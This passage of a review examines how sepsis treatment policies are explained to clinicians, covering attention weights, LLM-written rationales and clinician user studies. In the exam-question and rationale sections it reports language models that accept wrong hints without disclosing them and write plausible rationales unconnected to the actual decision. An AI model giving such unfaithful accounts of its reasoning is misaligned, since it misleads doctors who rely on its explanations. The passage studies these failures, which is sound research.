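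The third claim was that the program might be using the score displayed on the Amidar screen to keep track of its route, since the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. Each change altered how much reward the program earned, mostly because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to the original. The map looked nearly the same whether the program was playing well or badly, so nobody could have inferred the program's behaviour from the map. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

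For a sepsis policy, a suitable hypothesis might be "the policy recommends norepinephrine because lactate is high". A developer can test this by running the policy on recorded patients who resemble the man with pneumonia but have lower lactate and the differences in blood pressure and urine output that usually come with it. If the policy still recommends norepinephrine for nearly all of them, the bar for lactate did not explain the recommendation.

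## Attention weights and written rationales

Developers calculate attribution charts after training a policy. Some neural networks already compute a kind of importance score, called attention weights, while making a recommendation. The network uses these numbers to weight parts of its input, and developers often display them as an explanation. Developers can also have a language model explain the recommendation in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can read without learning to interpret a chart.

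### How attention weights a patient's history

A network with attention turns each time step t of the patient's record into two lists of numbers, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. It compares every key with another list, the query q, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

αₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ / √d), summed over all time steps j

Here d is the length of the lists. The network then passes on the weighted sum Σ αₜvₜ, so a time step with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing.

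A large weight does not mean that the time step decided the treatment. Suppose a very simple network computes each Q-value directly as a weighted sum over three time steps, whose comparisons with the query come to 2, 1 and 0:

| Time step | Attention weight | Value for norepinephrine | Value for fluid | Contribution to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midnight | 0.665 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 a.m. | 0.245 | 60 | 20 | 9.8 |
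| 8 a.m. | 0.090 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Q-value | | 45.8 | 36.0 | 9.8 |

A display of the weights would highlight midnight, although the preference for norepinephrine comes entirely from 4 a.m.

### The Deep Attention Q-Network

*Deep Attention Q-Network for Personalized Treatment Recommendation* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a sepsis policy that passes a patient's recent time steps, instead of only the current one, through several layers of attention. The query starts from a fixed dummy input, and a final layer computes the Q-values of all treatments from the same result. Each layer therefore has one set of weights for all treatments, which can't show why norepinephrine scored higher than fluid.

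Ma and colleagues argue that the attention weights are interpretable because they correlate with three signs of severe illness. The correlation was 0.63 with the SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) in the first layer, 0.72 with the change in that score in the second, and 0.58 with lactate in the third. They also plot each layer's weights for three patients alongside the measure that layer correlated with best. They conclude that the policy focuses on the periods when a patient was doing worst, much as a clinician would.

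The reward penalized high SOFA scores, rises in the score and high lactate, so a network that predicts the reward is likely to put weight on the time steps where these occur. It would do so even if these readings lowered every treatment's Q-value equally and left the choice unchanged, as the high lactate did in the previous section. Ma and colleagues also estimate a higher value for their policy (0.35) than for one with an older kind of memory (0.24) or for the clinicians' policy (0.07). This suggests that the history is useful, but it does not show that the highlighted hours explain a particular dose. To test that, developers could hide those hours and see whether the recommendation changes.

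### MeDT and the doctor's targets

Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues introduced the medical decision transformer (MeDT) in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024). They trained it to predict the doses that clinicians gave, based on the patient's earlier states and treatments, whether the patient survived, and how ill the patient was at the next time step. MeDT has no Q-values to compare. To get a recommendation, the user sets the outcome to survival and enters a target severity score for the next step, with separate parts for the heart and circulation, lungs, nervous system, kidneys, liver, blood and everything else.

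The doctor treating the man with pneumonia could set a target of a better circulation score in four hours, then a target of an unchanged one, and compare the doses the policy suggests. A fixed chart doesn't let her test the policy this way. But the suggested doses reflect what doctors gave to patients who reached each target, and those patients may have reached it because they were less ill to begin with.

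Asking the model for survival may also change its recommendations little. Suppose that, for patients in a given clinical state, doctors give norepinephrine to 20%, of whom 95% survive, and fluid to the other 80%, of whom 90% survive. About 21% of the survivors (0.19 / 0.91) received norepinephrine, so a model that imitates the treatment of survivors would still favour fluid, although norepinephrine has the higher survival rate. Abdul Rahman and colleagues suspect that MeDT mostly follows clinicians because more than 91% of the patient records it learned from ended in survival.

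The targets made little difference in the simulations, which used a simple rule rather than a clinician to choose them. The estimated severity score (lower is better) averaged 40.31 after ten steps with targets and 40.38 without.

MeDT's display does not show raw attention weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words from a text until a classifier changed its decision. Rankings that combined the attention weights with their gradients predicted the important words better than the weights alone. MeDT uses a method of this kind. In each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the layer's parallel sets of weights. With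 Ā for the result, it updates a table of relevance scores R by

R ← R + Ā · R

The relevance table starts with each input relevant only to itself, and the updates track how the layers mix the inputs. The gradient is computed for one output at a time, so norepinephrine and fluid can have different relevance maps. But setting negative products of gradient and attention weight to zero removes evidence against the chosen dose, so a doctor can't see which inputs nearly changed the recommendation.

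The evidence for the display is a pair of heatmaps for one sample patient's fifth treatment. Time steps 2 and 3 had the highest relevance, and the liver target ranked highest among the targets. Abdul Rahman and colleagues suggest that clinicians can use such maps to notice when the model relies on something clinically irrelevant. The heatmap alone can't show whether the policy really depends on the liver target, which might seem an odd basis for a dose of fluid or vasopressor. The developers could find out by changing the liver target and running the policy again.

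### Whether attention explains a prediction

Researchers in natural language processing had already debated this question. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on question-answering systems and text classifiers, including two that used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, one to detect diabetes and one to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia.

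Most of Jain and Wallace's networks were recurrent, meaning they process a text word by word and carry information along. On the two medical tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights, or searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly unchanged. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

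This can happen because a recurrent network mixes information from different words before it applies attention. If every position carries the same summary of the review, any set of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same result. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the correlation on the medical tasks rose to between 0.68 and 0.81. Diabetes detection was also a partial exception among the recurrent networks. A few words reveal the diagnosis, and when the network had predicted diabetes, moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

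Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parts that were trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had instead replaced the weights separately for each text, so no actual model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

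Wiegreffe and Pinter found that on two news datasets, equal weights for all words worked almost as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little about the predictions. For diabetes, equal weights reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.78 to 0.71. They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. For diabetes, such a network matched the original F1 score with substantially different weights, although Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how easily this can be done.

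They also gave various sets of weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation:

| Weights supplied to the simpler network | F1 for diabetes | F1 for anaemia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| From the original network | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| From a network trained to have different attention | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter, and for diabetes the alternatives are a poor substitute. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether the reader wants a plausible explanation, which is convincing, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They concede that their results should worry anyone who expects attention to provide a single faithful explanation. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a recommended dose needs a faithful explanation,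 so their defence of attention helps her only a little.

Neither paper studied treatment policies, so their results may not transfer directly. The Deep Attention Q-Network applies attention to separate time steps without first passing them through a recurrent network. In this respect it resembles the simpler networks, where attention agreed better with gradients. MeDT mixes information across time steps in every layer, so its raw attention weights would be harder to interpret.

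### When the history contains earlier treatments

A patient's history contains earlier treatments and their effects. If the man with pneumonia started norepinephrine at noon and his blood pressure had risen by four o'clock, the two entries carry some of the same information. A network could put its attention weight on either entry and recommend the same dose, so alternative sets of weights are probably easier to find in patient histories than in text such as film reviews.

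A large weight on the noon dose could also have several explanations. The policy may have learned that doctors usually continue a drug they have started, which is likely for MeDT because it was trained to predict their doses. Or the dose may reflect something the doctor saw but nobody recorded, such as mottled skin. The weight would be the same in either case, but only the second would give the doctor a medical reason to continue the drug.

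Earlier treatments make it harder to test a policy by deleting an input and checking whether the recommendation changes. Suppose developers delete a noon dose of a drug that raises blood pressure but leave the later rise in the record. The record now describes a patient who recovered without the drug, and developers learn little from it about how the policy responds to the real patient. A better test would change both the dose and the measurements it affected, which requires a model of what the drug does. Hiding both the dose and the rise avoids the inconsistency but doesn't show how much each one affected the recommendation.

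### Rationales written by a language model

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines an attention display with a written justification. The system chooses among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both. A reinforcement-learning agent weights 30 features of the patient, including earlier treatments, and the attention plot for one sample patient emphasizes blood pressure. However, if either of two other models predicts fluids or vasopressors with a probability above a set threshold, that treatment replaces the agent's choice, and the plot then shows the weights behind a choice that wasn't used.

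The written rationale comes afterwards:

1. The program locates the patient's state among groups of similar patients and combines it with the chosen treatment to form a query.
2. It searches a sepsis knowledge base, which experts selected, for the passages closest to the query.
3. It inserts those passages into a prompt, and a language model writes a justification of the treatment for this patient.

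The language model receives only the recommended treatment from the policy, without the Q-values, attention weights, runner-up treatment, or any information about which of the three models produced the recommendation. If one policy recommended a vasopressor because of fluid overload and another because the patient was already on one, the prompt for a given patient would be the same for both, and any difference between the rationales would be due to chance.

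The search also favours the treatment already chosen, because the treatment is part of the query. In one of the two sample rationales that Kumar and colleagues present as evidence, the language model justifies a vasopressor by citing persistent low blood pressure and raised lactate as signs of poor circulation. Doctors give fluid for the same reasons, so the sentence would still sound medically reasonable if "fluid" replaced "vasopressor therapy". The other sample justifies giving no treatment by citing stable vital signs and normal lactate. Both rationales are sensible, but neither contains information that could only have come from the policy.

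Kumar and colleagues report a language model temperature of 4.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and at 4.7, a word that was originally 100 times as likely as another becomes less than three times as likely. Unless the figure is a misprint, repeated requests would produce very different text for the same decision.

Delphi, by contrast, also gives its language model the Q-values and active rules. The text can then reflect more of the decision, though the language model may still not use this information.

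### Swapping the action

Developers can test whether a written rationale depends on the policy's choice by giving the language model a treatment that the policy did not choose. For each patient state in a sample, they would generate one rationale for the real recommendation and one for an alternative presented as the recommendation. They would need to rerun the search for passages for the alternative, since the search is part of the system. Doctors who don't know which rationale is which would then judge whether each one disputes the treatment and guess which treatment the policy recommended.

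If the language model disputes 30 of 100 swapped treatments but also 28 of 100 real ones, its objections are almost useless for telling whether a treatment came from the policy. If it disputes neither, it will justify whatever treatment it is given. The prompt should allow it to answer that the patient's data don't support the treatment, because asking it to explain a decision encourages it to defend that decision.

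The choice of alternative treatment matters because a language model might flag a litre of fluid for a patient with flooded lungs from general medical knowledge alone. That would be a useful safety check, but it wouldn't show that the model has information about the policy, and the same model might also flag the policy's real advice whenever that advice is unusual. For the man with pneumonia, fluid and norepinephrine are both defensible. A writer that receives only his state and a treatment has no way to determine which one the policy recommended, so "I cannot tell" would be the honest answer.

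A system that passes could still give the wrong reasons, so developers should also test the cited reasons on the policy itself, as the previous section described for lactate.

### Tests on medical exam questions

Researchers have run related tests on language models that explain their own answers to exam questions. In the test closest to an action swap, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on American licensing exams. Without a hint, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. When a hint named a wrong option, they chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations for those answers, and the other two models almost never did.

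The models could have rejected the exam hint. In a pipeline like the one Kumar and colleagues built, the language model receives the treatment as a settled decision, so it has even less reason to reject it. However, an exam hint is presented as the correct answer, and a model might accept a treatment recommendation less readily if the prompt included an instruction to check it.

Afolabi and colleagues also removed the stated steps of reasoning from the question one at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In a similar experiment, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only about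 9%, so a second model's agreement on the answer does little to confirm the first model's reasons.

The other 77% or 90% of the reasons were not necessarily false. As with Gross's pruning of inputs, removing one of two overlapping reasons can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both. This may be why Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%). They infer from this that correct answers can come from shortcuts, but correct answers may instead have more evidence behind them. Chance could add to the difference, since a model that gives two options similar probabilities may change its answer on a second attempt with nothing removed. A removal study would therefore need a control that repeats the question unchanged, and an action-swap study would need one that repeats it with the original treatment.

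*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer with how much the model's explanations imply that it does. On MedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), where 1 is perfect agreement. The more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. Clinical test results tended to have large effects on the answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this.

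Doctors' ratings of the text can't replace such experiments. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that raters using a checklist can confirm that an explanation is complete and medically correct even if the stated reasons did not produce the answer. In the exam studies, the same model at least produced both the answer and the reasons. When a separate policy chooses the treatment, the language model can report the policy's reasons only if developers supply them, for example by providing the runner-up treatment, the gap in Q-values, and a change in the patient's state that would reverse the recommendation.

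## What clinicians say about explanations and what they prescribe

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning policy for treating sepsis. In two experiments, researchers showed intensive-care clinicians its real recommendations, with and without an explanation, and recorded which treatments the clinicians then chose. Most other studies of clinicians and explanations use models that predict a diagnosis or a risk.

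### Four patients and four displays

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* reports a study of 24 clinicians from a large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were attending physicians (the most senior grade), three were fellows in training, and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. In a video call, each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real patients from MIMIC-IV. They chose whether to increase, reduce or maintain each of two treatments, fluid and vasopressor.

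The clinicians saw the patients in random order but the displays in a fixed order. They treated the first patient without any AI advice. For the second, they saw a recommendation in plain text, and for the third, they also saw the SHAP chart, which shows why the program put the patient in a particular group. For the fourth, they saw the bar chart of five treatments ranked by Q-value. After each decision, they rated the advice and their own confidence on 7-point scales.

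Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than as text alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43). Their rating of how much the advice added to their confidence was also 1.08 points higher with the chart. For the ranked alternatives, the paper reports a 0.75-point difference in usefulness, which was not significant, and it is unclear which display was used as the comparison.

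The clinicians' choices hardly changed. They agreed with the AI on both treatments in about 42% of decisions with each of the three AI displays, and in 33% when they saw no advice. With 24 decisions per display, that is a difference of about two decisions. The 95% intervals are 24% to 61% for each AI display and 18% to 53% for no advice, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of the charts, or of the advice itself.

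The 42% probably also overstates the program's influence. In two of the four cases, the AI recommended what most of the attending physicians in the study chose without it, so a clinician could agree with the AI without being influenced by it. This happened even though the team had picked moments when the AI disagreed with what doctors usually did in that patient group. Participants departed from the attendings' majority choice in 36 of the 72 decisions made with AI advice, and only six of those 36 fully matched the AI. So about 24 of the roughly 30 decisions that agreed with the AI also agreed with most of the attendings.

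Agreement with the attendings' majority choice was 63% without AI and 50% with it, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that the advice may have moved people away from the typical choice without bringing them to the AI's. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers defined the majority choice from the attendings' own decisions without AI, so agreement in that condition was bound to look high.

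The researchers showed the displays in a fixed order so that clinicians could get used to the program gradually, but this confounded the effect of each display with practice. By the time clinicians saw the SHAP chart, they had already dealt with two patients and one recommendation, and may have rated the advice higher because the program had become familiar. They also rated cases 1.08 points more difficult with the ranked alternatives than with no AI. The team thinks the charts made clinicians consider more factors, and some of the clinicians' comments support this, but the ranked alternatives always came with the last patient of the session, when people may have been tired. Varying the order between clinicians would have separated the effects of the displays from those of practice and fatigue.

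### Clinicians who negotiated with the program

From the recordings, the researchers identified four ways of responding to the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They either followed it completely or overrode it |
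| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

Experience did not seem to determine whether clinicians relied on the program. Both clinicians who relied on it were attendings, but so were five of the seven who ignored it.

The negotiators made 36 decisions with AI advice. In 14, they accepted the recommendation for fluid or for vasopressor but not for both. In 12, they discussed the specific dose, usually to reject it. Other negotiators agreed with the plan but changed the timing. One doctor had no real objection to a small dose of norepinephrine, but would have given fluid first and added the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours.

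The doctor treating the man with pneumonia might do the same, giving him half a litre now and starting norepinephrine later if his blood pressure stays low. A study that measures agreement would count her as disagreeing with the program, even though she may end up giving everything it recommended. The Q-value on her screen would not apply to her plan either, because it is calculated for starting both treatments now.

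Negotiators gave the advice an average usefulness rating of 4.6, compared with 2.8 from everyone else. They also used the charts most, as evidence for or against the recommendation. One had planned to restart a vasopressor, saw from the ranked alternatives that few clinicians had done so in similar patients, and gave fluid instead. Here the information about other clinicians' choices seems to have mattered at least as much as the Q-values. Other participants disliked that information because they thought it would teach novices the common mistakes of less experienced doctors.

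Another negotiator rejected the advice because of the SHAP chart. It listed low blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function and hydration, and the clinician could not see why that would favour fluid over a vasopressor. A third participant had assumed that the recommendation depended on central venous pressure, but found urea nitrogen on the chart instead and described spending mental energy guessing where the advice came from. Both took the chart to explain the treatment, but it explains only the grouping.

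### Objections that an explanation can't answer

Many of the clinicians' complaints were about the policy itself. The AI Clinician's fluid levels are low because most of the recorded four-hour steps involved little fluid. The third of the five levels is 75 mL over four hours. One participant had never ordered so little and compared it to sprinkling water on the patient.

Clinicians accepted four-hour steps for stable patients, but some would not commit to a risky treatment for that long. They would give fluid, check after an hour or two whether it had worked, and decide again. Eleven said they would first want more information from the bedside. They might raise the patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. The program has no access to such tests, and some participants trusted the tests more than any of the program's data.

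Eight clinicians expected the program to follow the sepsis guidelines, which recommend about 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. When it recommended a vasopressor first, some took this as a sign that it was wrong. The program may have learned something useful about early vasopressors, but nothing on the screen suggested this. Several said their trust would depend on having read published evidence, preferably from a randomised trial, before using the program.

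A smaller London study of the AI Clinician found similar reactions. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight or nine intensive-care doctors and nurses at three hospitals (the paper gives both numbers). Some worked through the case of a 45-year-old woman whose doctors, from the fourth hour on, had given her considerably more vasopressor, and less fluid, than the program recommended.

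A senior nurse in that study could not understand why the program continued a small dose of vasopressor after the woman's blood pressure had reached its target. The reason may involve later steps, such as a predicted fall in her blood pressure if the drug were stopped. A chart of influential variables would not show this, but a comparison of the likely outcomes of stopping and continuing the drug might.

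Participants told Micocci and colleagues that they wanted a clear rationale for the program's advice and preferred advice that matched their own view. When it didn't match, they would ask a colleague. A first-year doctor would follow the program on a night shift only if its advice seemed sensible and agreed with the doctor's own view. Doctors who use a program this way may feel more confident, but the program will rarely change their treatment.

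### Eighty-six doctors and exact doses

In the first experiment, a clinician who chose to increase fluids counted as agreeing with the AI whether she meant 75 mL or a litre. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked for exact doses in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They recruited 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience, and each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour for 16 patients. The first four patients were the same for everyone and served as practice.

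The other 12 came from a pool of 24 patients in MIMIC-III. Experts chose half of the pool to include cases where the AI Clinician agreed with the original doctors on both drugs, one, or neither. A clustering algorithm picked the other half as typical sepsis patients.

Every doctor saw four kinds of display, each with different patients: the patient's data alone, the data with the range of doses other doctors had given to patients in the same clinical state, the data with the AI's doses, and the data with the AI's doses and an explanation. Half of the doctors who saw a given patient had one display and half had another. The researchers also varied the order of the trials, which avoids the main weakness of the first experiment.

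The explanation listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the average of the group the AI Clinician had put him in. Like the SHAP chart, it describes only the grouping, and it may not show what distinguishes the group. If nearly all patients have a normal sodium level, sodium could top the list for the man with pneumonia, even though his level would fit hundreds of other groups equally well. Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

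The researchers compared doses for the same patients with and without the extra information:

| Added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid (mL per hour) | p-value | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

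A shift of 90 mL per hour is large compared with the program's recommendation for the man with pneumonia, which comes to at most 45 mL per hour. But the shifts are absolute differences, so an increase or a decrease of 50 mL counts as 50. Some of each figure is also ordinary variation, because two groups of doctors would not prescribe exactly the same doses even without advice. For example, the shift of 70 mL from seeing other doctors' doses was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

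The most important comparison, between the last two rows, shows no sign that the explanation made the advice more influential, although a small effect remains possible. Doctors took an average of 79 seconds per patient with the AI's doses alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance, so they either read the explanation quickly or paid it little attention. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the doses alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or that doctors facing one patient after another may have decided early on whether to bother with the explanations.

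Advice also made doctors' prescriptions more alike when the recommended dose was lower than the one they chose unaided, and more varied when it was higher. This may be partly because doses can't go below zero, which leaves little room for disagreement at the low end. A hospital that introduced such a program to make treatment more consistent might therefore succeed for some patients but make it less consistent for others.

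Doctors' attitudes to AI, which the team measured beforehand with four questions, had no significant relation to how closely they followed the advice. Their experience had no significant relation to how closely they followed the advice on fluid. The paper reports no significant association for vasopressor either, although the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. The correlation was −0.086, so experience would account for less than 1% of the variation.

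### Ratings and prescriptions

After the experiment, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave them an average of 2.22 and consultants 1.97. The ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the advice that came with explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may not be a valid way to assess explanations.

One could argue for a milder conclusion, because a doctor may find an explanation useful when it shows her that the advice is wrong, in which case she would rate it highly and prescribe something else. Each doctor also gave a single rating for all the explanations, which is a crude measure to compare with doses for individual patients. But developers should not rely on ratings to predict whether an explanation will change prescriptions, because in the first experiment ratings rose without a measurable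 change in treatment, and in the second they did not predict the doses.

Neither experiment can show whether the clinicians' decisions got better or worse, since nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. Suppose a new chart leads doctors to follow the program in ten more of every 100 cases where they disagree with it. The experiment would record the same ten-point rise in agreement whether the program's treatment was better in seven of those ten cases or in only three, even though the chart would do more harm than good if it were three.

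Medical records do not supply the answer either, because they show only how a patient fared under the treatment received. Expert opinion is not much more reliable. For a 63-year-old woman in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the original clinician had increased the vasopressor and left fluid unchanged, while most of the attendings in the study did the reverse. The AI agreed with the attendings, so whether a participant was right to follow it depends on whose decision is taken as the standard. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing obviously dangerous advice, but that leaves out the ordinary cases in which several treatments are defensible.

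In studies where researchers have a reference answer, explanations have sometimes improved clinicians' accuracy. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that recommended insulin doses alone did little for accuracy, while doses with reasonable explanations improved it significantly. The developers had revised their explanations with clinicians' help, so the weak effect in the sepsis experiment may be partly due to its poor explanation. The setting may also matter, because adjusting insulin is usually less urgent than treating septic shock.

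### Which explanations clinicians prefer

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of explanation types, though it tested a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours, not a reinforcement-learning treatment policy. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians saw five synthetic patients whom the network had classed as high-risk, with three explanations of each prediction.

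The explanations were an attribution chart, a counterfactual that would have put the patient below the high-risk threshold, and a rule. The rule listed a few conditions, such as a heart rate above 92 and a respiratory rate above 20, that were enough to keep the prediction high whatever the other measurements were. The rule resembles a single path through a decision tree.

Participants rated three statements about each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also ranked the five most important signs of the patient's risk before seeing any explanation, and could revise the ranking after each one:

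| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It helped me understand the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes made to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution scored highest on every measure, and its lead was statistically significant, but the differences were small, around a fifth of a point on the rating scales. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey, attribution led significantly only on how much they felt it had influenced them, not on trust or understanding.

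The ranking task also favoured attribution, because participants had to list the most important variables and an attribution chart is a list of important variables. The charts showed five to seven variables, including any that appeared in the other two explanations, while counterfactuals and rules averaged about four. Asking participants what would have to change for the patient to be out of danger might have favoured counterfactuals.

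Of the participants, 46% wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 77% preferred a chart of the top few variables to a complete one. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them than before, whereas nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to alter.

These preferences only partly carry over to treatment policies. The network has one output to explain, the patient's risk, whereas a treatment policy has several, each with its own attribution chart. Clinicians might like all of these charts equally, including one that gave the wrong reason for the treatment. The study also never paired an explanation with a prediction known to be wrong, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

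The Australian study *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens when explanations conflict. The researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care about a program that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. This too is a prediction model, not a reinforcement-learning policy. In one scenario, two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert, and only one put the vital sign that had triggered the alert at the top. In the other, both methods identified the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

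Most participants did not mind the conflict as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and several pointed out that doctors often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. This is a sensible way to treat an alarm, but the researchers had chosen these alerts because they were correct, and a nurse who receives a new alert does not know whether it is correct.

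Conflicting reasons matter more when the program recommends a treatment. If one explanation attributes a vasopressor recommendation to fluid overload and another to low blood pressure, a doctor who knows that the overload reading is an error would want to know which one the program relied on. Examining the patient won't tell her. One senior doctor interviewed by Rahman and colleagues would trust such a program to list the patients who needed attention first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

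Participants also thought explanations matter most while a tool is new and for less experienced staff. Once a tool had proved accurate over time, they expected to look at its explanations less often.

### How often clinicians open an explanation

All the studies so far showed clinicians the explanation automatically. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, made it optional. Forty-two clinicians from 23 British hospitals decided whether each of 12 patients could switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, with or without advice from an AI system. When an explanation was available, they used it 9% of the time.

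If each clinician had the AI's advice for half of the patients, clinicians had about 252 chances to open an explanation and did so about 23 times. Just over half of the participants opened at least one, so very few can have opened a second. Those who opened one may have looked out of curiosity and found nothing they needed.

The system is probably a version of the one in *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, which used supervised learning and compared predictions with labels from patient records. Switching to tablets is a yes-or-no decision that allows more time for thought than treating septic shock does. A doctor choosing between fluid and norepinephrine in septic shock may have more questions about the advice and less time to read the answers.

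Here too, what clinicians said did not match what they did. Half disagreed that the system had changed their decisions, but across the group, where the advice made a measurable difference, it made clinicians more likely to keep patients on intravenous treatment. Some of those who reported no influence may have been right, since the change appeared only in the group's combined decisions. The clinicians rated the system's usability fairly high, at 72.3 out of 100, although they had mostly not opened its explanations.

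### Trees and counterfactual histories

Neither of the two AI Clinician experiments included a decision tree or a history counterfactual. Research on explanations in sepsis seldom covers clinicians' behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models that predict sepsis outcomes, counts 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, usually SHAP or a ranking of variables, but few of them showed how the explanations would change what clinicians do.

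The closest thing to a clinical test of trees is a small survey by Pace and colleagues, in which five British physicians rated trees as very easy to understand. The physicians preferred them to a display that plots the model's changing belief about a patient and marks the boundaries at which its decision changes. But these trees only imitate doctors' decisions, and the physicians rated only how understandable they were, so the survey provides no evidence on whether a tree would have changed their treatment choices.

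History counterfactuals have had even less testing. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated their form of chart review on simulated patients, and no published experiment appears to have had a group of clinicians carry out such reviews. The closest evidence is one psychologist's opinion of a single reconstructed course of therapy for depression. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) presents a method for involving clinicians in the design of reinforcement-learning studies, before a policy is used with patients.

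In a suitable experiment, researchers would give reviewers the full charts of past patients, some with a counterfactual history and some without, and count the errors the reviewers found in the policy or the records. The researchers could plant some of the errors, as Oberst and Sontag did by hiding blood glucose from their model. They would then know the right answers, which they don't when they ask doctors to choose a dose.

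## Whether explanations help clinicians reject unsafe advice

A common argument for explanations is that a doctor who sees why a program recommends a treatment will be better at catching its mistakes. Researchers can test this by deliberately having the program recommend plainly dangerous doses.

### From a flaw in the advice to a rejection

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, describe how this should work. Slightly adapted, their account has four steps:

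1. The program recommends a bad treatment.
2. The explanation contains some sign of what is wrong.
3. The clinician notices it.
4. She rejects the treatment because of it.

Suppose the program's policy tends to repeat the last dose, so it recommends another litre of fluid for the man with pneumonia when his lungs are already filling up. The doctor would see a sign of the fault if a chart listed "fluid in the previous four hours" at the top, but not if it showed only low blood pressure and high lactate, which are ordinary reasons to give fluid.

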